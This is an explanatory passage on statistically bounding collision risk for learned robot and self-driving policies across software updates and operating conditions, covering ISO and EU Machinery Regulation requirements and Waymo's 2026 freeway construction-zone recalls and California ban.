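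Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for fatal accidents involving self-driving cars. The old version had to drive 69 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as a human driver. The new version then needed no death-free miles of its own if assessors were 100% confident that it was at least as safe as the old one, about 19 million if they were 99% confident, and about 170 million if they were 80% confident.

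With 1,000 old windows and a 99% belief that the update did not make the robot more dangerous, the developer could release the new version without testing it. That conclusion depends on the 99%, which the old version's clean record can't justify. A history of comparable updates could, but it would have to be long. If none of 20 such updates made a robot more dangerous, the 95% upper bound on the share of harmful updates is still 14%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 harmless updates, and the developer would have to know the effect of each one. Amir and colleagues found that policies can lose verified properties during further training, which is a reason not to assume a high figure. A proof that the new weights preserve the old version's safe choices would be better support.

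The belief that the new conditions are no worse is easier to support when only the surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider an unchanged self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving, where difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence that the chance of failure was at most 0.1% per scenario was 84.4% without any winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. The winter scenarios added only as much confidence as about 120 more summer scenarios would have, and further winter driving would have added little. The researchers leave software updates to future work.

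An operator can gather the missing evidence gradually through a cautious release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which the operator deploys vehicles in stages. At each stage, conservative inference gives a lower bound on the chance of completing the next period without a failure, and safe operation raises that bound.

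### Several operating conditions at once

The permitted error must also be divided among all the conditions for which a developer claims safety. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested policies that a customer can run but not inspect. They combined three levels of sensor noise with three levels of motor noise and ran 10,000 simulated episodes in each of the nine settings. An episode failed if the robot didn't complete its task or exceeded a safety budget. A setting passed if the upper bound on its failure probability was at most 5%. To be 90% confident that all nine bounds held, they allowed each a 10% / 9, or about 1.1%, chance of being wrong.

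The correction kept some policies from passing. A policy for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of episodes without added noise, and it did not pass because its corrected upper bound was 5.10%. If the full 10% error allowance had been used for this setting alone, the bound would have been about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed. The correction also kept a policy for a simulated four-legged robot from passing. That policy failed in 4.64% of episodes in one noisy setting and had a corrected bound of 5.14%. If the car's failure rate had stayed the same, about 50% more episodes would have been enough for its policy to pass, but only if GS and colleagues had planned them in advance.

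A test that reports which conditions a robot passes must divide the allowed error among them. A hospital that accepts the corridor robot only if it passes in *every* condition doesn't have to, because a robot that is too dangerous in one condition must still pass the test there, which happens at most 5% of the time. For nine conditions, the hospital therefore needs 299 clean windows in each, or 7.5 hours of driving in total. A map of safe and unsafe conditions needs 517 in each, or about 13 hours. If the developer may also submit ten versions, the map needs 746 in each.

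The 90% confidence in *CORE-RL* applies separately to each policy and each type of noise. A customer who tries four policies and buys the one that passes has the same problem as a developer who tests four versions. The confidence also covers only the nine settings tested, not the noise levels between them. One policy for a simulated robot that drives to a goal failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise and in 38.9% with 5% random sensor noise, so its noise limit lies between those two levels. The same policy passed in all nine settings of another kind of disturbance, with sensor errors of up to 6%, so a pass under one kind of noise can't replace a test under another.

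## What standards and law require, and how deployed fleets handle a fault

A manufacturer who has bounded the corridor robot's collision probability must still meet the standards and laws for machines. The probabilities in these rules are usually for the failure of a protective device, not for a collision.

### Dangerous failures per hour

ISO 13849-1 is the international standard for the parts of a machine's control system that protect people. It applies to *safety functions*, such as stopping the wheels when a laser scanner detects someone within a metre. A *dangerous failure* leaves the function unable to do its job, as when a relay sticks and keeps the motors powered. The standard defines five *performance levels* by the average rate of such failures:

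| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

To choose a level, the designer considers whether an injury could be serious, whether people are often near the hazard, and whether they could usually avoid it. A heavy delivery robot could seriously injure someone and is near people all day, so its stop function needs level d if people can usually step aside and level e if they can't.

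Engineers calculate the hardware's failure rate from the reliability of the components, any duplicate circuits and the share of faults that self-tests detect. They have no comparable rate for software, so the standard prescribes how to develop and test it.

A performance level limits the rate of dangerous failures in a safety function, which is different from the rate of collisions. Level d allows at most 0.000001 dangerous failures per hour, while keeping the corridor robot's collision risk to 1% per eight-hour shift allows about 0.00125 collisions per hour. Because these rates count different events, a robot with a level d stop function isn't necessarily 1,250 times safer than the shift limit requires.

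The earlier robot's safety filter misses one dangerous proposal in a hundred, so the robot collides in 0.005% of ten-second windows. An hour has 360 such windows, which gives an average of 0.018 collisions per hour. None of these collisions involves a component failure. The stop function could therefore meet level d even though the robot collides 18,000 times as often as that level allows the function's parts to fail.

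A hardware fault can also occur without causing a collision, for example if a technician finds a stuck relay before the robot next has to stop for somebody. If each dangerous failure causes at most one collision before someone takes the robot out of service, hardware faults add at most 0.000001 collisions per hour to the 0.018. The performance level supports one assumption behind a guarantee, that the scanner and brakes work, but provides no evidence about the policy's choices or about people whom a working scanner fails to detect.

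### Industrial robots

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. The revision specifies requirements for safety functions in more detail than the 2011 edition and includes the rules for sharing a workspace with people, previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066.

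Two of those rules resemble the filters of Thumm and colleagues. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot stays far enough from people to stop before it touches them. Under *power and force limiting*, it may touch them, but only below force and pressure limits that depend on the part of the body touched. Neither rule sets a permitted probability of collision. A learned policy can choose the arm's movements as long as the safety functions enforce these limits whatever the policy outputs.

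The corridor robot is a service robot, so it falls under a different standard, ISO 13482. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a new edition of the standard was in the final stage of approval in September 2026.

### Humanoids and other balancing robots

Cutting the power makes most robot arms and wheeled robots safe, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over. If the centre of mass of a 60-kilogram robot drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 410 joules. The same robot walking at half a metre per second has only 7.5 joules of kinetic energy. A standard for such robots therefore has to define a safe way to stop as well as a safe speed.

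ISO has been preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. As of September 2026 it had no publication date, and Le Fil Robotique reported that none of the five ISO texts relevant to humanoid or legged robots examined in a buyers' guide had been published. Standards also get little attention in the research literature. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and that the adaptation of key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

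China has moved faster. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reported that the country's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. One gives general terms and a common framework, four cover perception, planning, motion control and handling objects, and the sixth describes a simulated environment where different companies' robots are tested in the same scenes. The recommended top speed near people is 0.5 metres per second, about half an adult's strolling pace.

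Among other requirements, the robot must update its information about its own joints and posture at least 200 times per second and calculate a whole-body movement within 20 milliseconds. A single arm must pick up rigid objects at least 90% of the time and soft or fragile ones at least 85%.

A success rate like this means little without the number of trials. Showing a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence takes 29 successes in a row. Even then, a high success rate can't replace a safety figure, as Fan and colleagues' results showed.

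The speed limit reduces risk because a slower robot stops sooner and hits with less energy. But the probability of a collision also depends on what the robot detects and how people move.

More standards are likely in China. In August 2026 China's industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The planned subjects include test methods and safety governance.

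### Learning safety functions under the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers machines from circular saws to mobile robots but excludes road vehicles. Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves. As the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains, six categories with a higher risk always need an assessment by an outside body. Two of the six involve machine learning:

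- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions
- machines with such systems built in, although here the outside assessment covers only the learning system

The outside assessor is a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU country has designated for this work. The manufacturer can choose among three procedures: the notified body examines the design and the manufacturer then makes every unit to match, the notified body approves the manufacturer's whole quality system, or the notified body checks each machine individually.

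Whether the corridor robot needs this assessment depends on what its network does. The regulation defines a safety function as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A learned policy that only steers arguably isn't a safety function if a separate filter without machine learning stops the robot near people, but a neural network that detects people in the way and triggers the brakes is. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to separate a large policy from a small filter.

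The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after installation, or it could also include networks whose weights are fixed after training. The difference matters because most policies in published verification work are of the second kind.

Even on the narrow reading, a fixed network might need outside assessment. A second list in the regulation includes devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions. Manufacturers may assess products on this list themselves only if they follow harmonised standards (European standards that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose) or similar EU specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. As of August 2026, no harmonised standards on AI were available under the regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation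 that works on occupational risks. A neural person detector sold as a separate product would therefore probably need assessment by a notified body.

The regulation also prohibits a learning machine's control system from making it act outside its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. A robot that keeps training in the hospital would therefore need an enforced limit on how much it can change, such as the certified box of weights that Anisimov and colleagues use.

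The machine must also be able to show which safety software is installed. Each version uploaded after sale must stay in a log for five years, and the manufacturer of a learning system must make it possible to keep data on the system's safety-related decisions for one year. These records would help an investigator find out which policy was running when a robot hit someone. They don't include versions that failed a test before release, although a reader of the test results would need to know how many there were.

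### When a changed robot needs a new assessment

The regulation calls some changes *substantial modifications*. A business that makes one takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, including a new conformity assessment. The definition applies to physical and digital changes after sale, so it can include new network weights, but a change has to meet all of these conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
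2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. As a result, the machine needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or additional measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

These are some possible changes to the corridor robot:

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer installs a retrained policy as a planned update | No, because the manufacturer planned it |
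| A contractor retrains the policy to drive faster, and the robot now needs another scanner connected to its stop function | Yes |
| A contractor retrains the policy and the collision risk doubles, but the robot needs no new protective device | Apparently not |
| A contractor fits a tall cabinet, and the robot needs extra weight at the bottom so that it doesn't tip over | Yes |

The third row is a weakness from the point of view of probabilistic guarantees. A rise in the collision probability from 0.5% to 1% can matter a great deal to people in the corridor, but whether the change meets the legal definition depends on which protective measures it makes necessary. The answer could therefore depend on the assessor's judgement of what the higher risk requires.

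The manufacturer remains responsible for a machine after a planned update. It must keep the declaration of conformity up to date, and the risk assessment for a self-evolving machine must include hazards from its intended evolution that were foreseeable at the time of sale. Authorities can order corrective action, a withdrawal or a recall when a machine presents a risk, even if it complies with the regulation. New weights can invalidate a technical safety certificate whether or not they legally count as a substantial modification.

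### Whether the rules accept a probability bound

A bound such as "at most a 1% chance of collision in ten seconds" is not sufficient proof under any of these rules that a learned policy is safe. The Machinery Regulation comes closest to using such a figure, because it defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm and requires the manufacturer to estimate both. The manufacturer could include a verified bound in that estimate, along with its time horizon, confidence level and assumptions.

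The regulation sets no acceptable probability, however. It requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards or, where they can't, to minimise the risks, taking the state of the art into account. A robot that meets a 1% limit could still fail this requirement if better brakes would reduce the risk to 0.1%.

In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved most of the technical rules for AI in machinery out of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must add corresponding AI-specific requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation's general safety requirements apply earlier, from January 2027. Until the AI-specific requirements apply, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, once these are officially recognised.

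The AI Act's own testing rules, in Article 9, require developers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. If the Commission carries this wording over, a failure bound with a confidence level would be a natural way to meet the requirement. The manufacturer would still have to justify the threshold, because Article 9 gives no number.

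### Waymo's cars in freeway closures

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has far more experience in shared spaces than any operator of delivery robots. Its software relies heavily on machine learning and drives among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. In 2026 it repeatedly failed at the rare task of recognising that part of a freeway was closed for construction.

The first known failures that year were in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and filed a recall in June. In the United States, a software recall is a formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, and the remedy can be an update instead of a garage visit. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reported that the recall covered 3,871 vehicles, which would avoid freeways until they received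 the update. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

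The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the order covers both of the company's permits, for passenger service and driverless testing. A DMV spokesperson told the broadcaster KQED that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The spokesperson also said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the new incidents came after similar incidents on 18 May and the restrictions and corrective actions that followed them.

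Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). City rides continued, as did freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel. In the terms used for the corridor robot, the regulator and the company narrowed the operating conditions to exclude the place where the fault had appeared.

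The fault was still unresolved in late November. The DMV requires Waymo to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction, and Potter reported that the agency had given no timetable. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reported two recalls, one of which had no remedy yet.

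Because the cars run identical software, an operator can take every one off the freeway within days, which nobody could do with thousands of human drivers. But it also means that a fault in one car is usually a fault in all of them. The three cars on Route 101 made the same mistake in the same place, so they don't count as three independent trials.

### What the fleet's crash record can show

Waymo's analysis found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026). The company also reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

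Over 270 million miles, chance is unlikely to explain an 82% reduction in injury crashes. If, for illustration, comparable human drivers had 4 injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over that distance, and an 82% reduction would leave about 194. Allowing for random variation in that count, the 95% confidence interval for the true reduction is about 79% to 84%.

A larger uncertainty is whether the human drivers are comparable. They have to drive in the same cities, on similar roads and at similar times, and their crashes have to be recorded as reliably as Waymo's. Collecting more miles would not correct a mismatch in any of these. Waymo also did the analysis itself.

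Even with a perfect comparison, the 82% is an average over several years of driving and many software versions, so it doesn't show how safe a newly installed version is. At the illustrative rates, the fleet has 0.72 injury crashes per million miles. If a new version drives a million miles without an injury crash, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 3 per million miles. The company could conclude that the new version is safer than the human drivers, but not that it is as safe as the old one, because a version four times as dangerous could also drive that far without an injury crash.

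Detecting a doubling of the crash rate takes much longer. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and about an 80% chance of detecting the doubling would require about 13 million miles. Over that distance, the worse version would have 18 or 19 injury crashes instead of 9. A fleet that drove 3 million miles a week would need more than four weeks to drive that far, and people would continue to be injured during that time.

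Road tests before release are shorter still. California's rules from April 2026 require 50,000 miles in each test phase for light vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). If a car completes that distance without an injury crash, the upper bound on its injury-crash rate is 60 per million miles, 15 times the illustrative human rate. The tests can expose frequent faults, but they can't establish that a car is safer than a human driver. Other safeguards in the rules include stricter safety criteria for permits and more data reporting (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

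California also reviews some changes separately. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, handled Waymo's request to approve a new vehicle platform and an updated passenger safety plan, as CPUC (2026) recorded in August. A software update can change the driving just as much as a new vehicle can, but it is harder for a regulator to notice because the car looks the same.

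A rare manoeuvre can be dangerous without noticeably affecting the fleet average. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 involves a freeway closure and that injury crashes are 100 times as frequent there as elsewhere. The 270 million miles would include 2,700 such miles and about 0.2 expected injury crashes. Adding 0.2 to the other 194 crashes would leave the reduction at 82%.

The Route 101 incident caused no injuries, so it wouldn't have changed the figure either, even if it had happened before July. The DMV could therefore call freeway driving an imminent hazard while Waymo's average remained correct. That average hides the risk to construction workers in a closed lane, just as an average over ten hospital corridors hides the risk to people in the one narrow corridor.

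A regulator estimating this risk would need to know how many closures the cars encountered as well as how many they entered. A dozen entries would mean a failure rate of 1.2% if the cars had encountered 1,000 closures, and 0.012% if they had encountered 100,000. Once Waymo has a corrected version, it could test it at closures with staff at the wheel. As with the corridor windows, 299 separate closures without a mistake would support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate per closure with 95% confidence, but only if they resembled the closures the cars encounter in service. Cones in daylight may be much easier to recognise than a few lights and a parked truck on a wet night.
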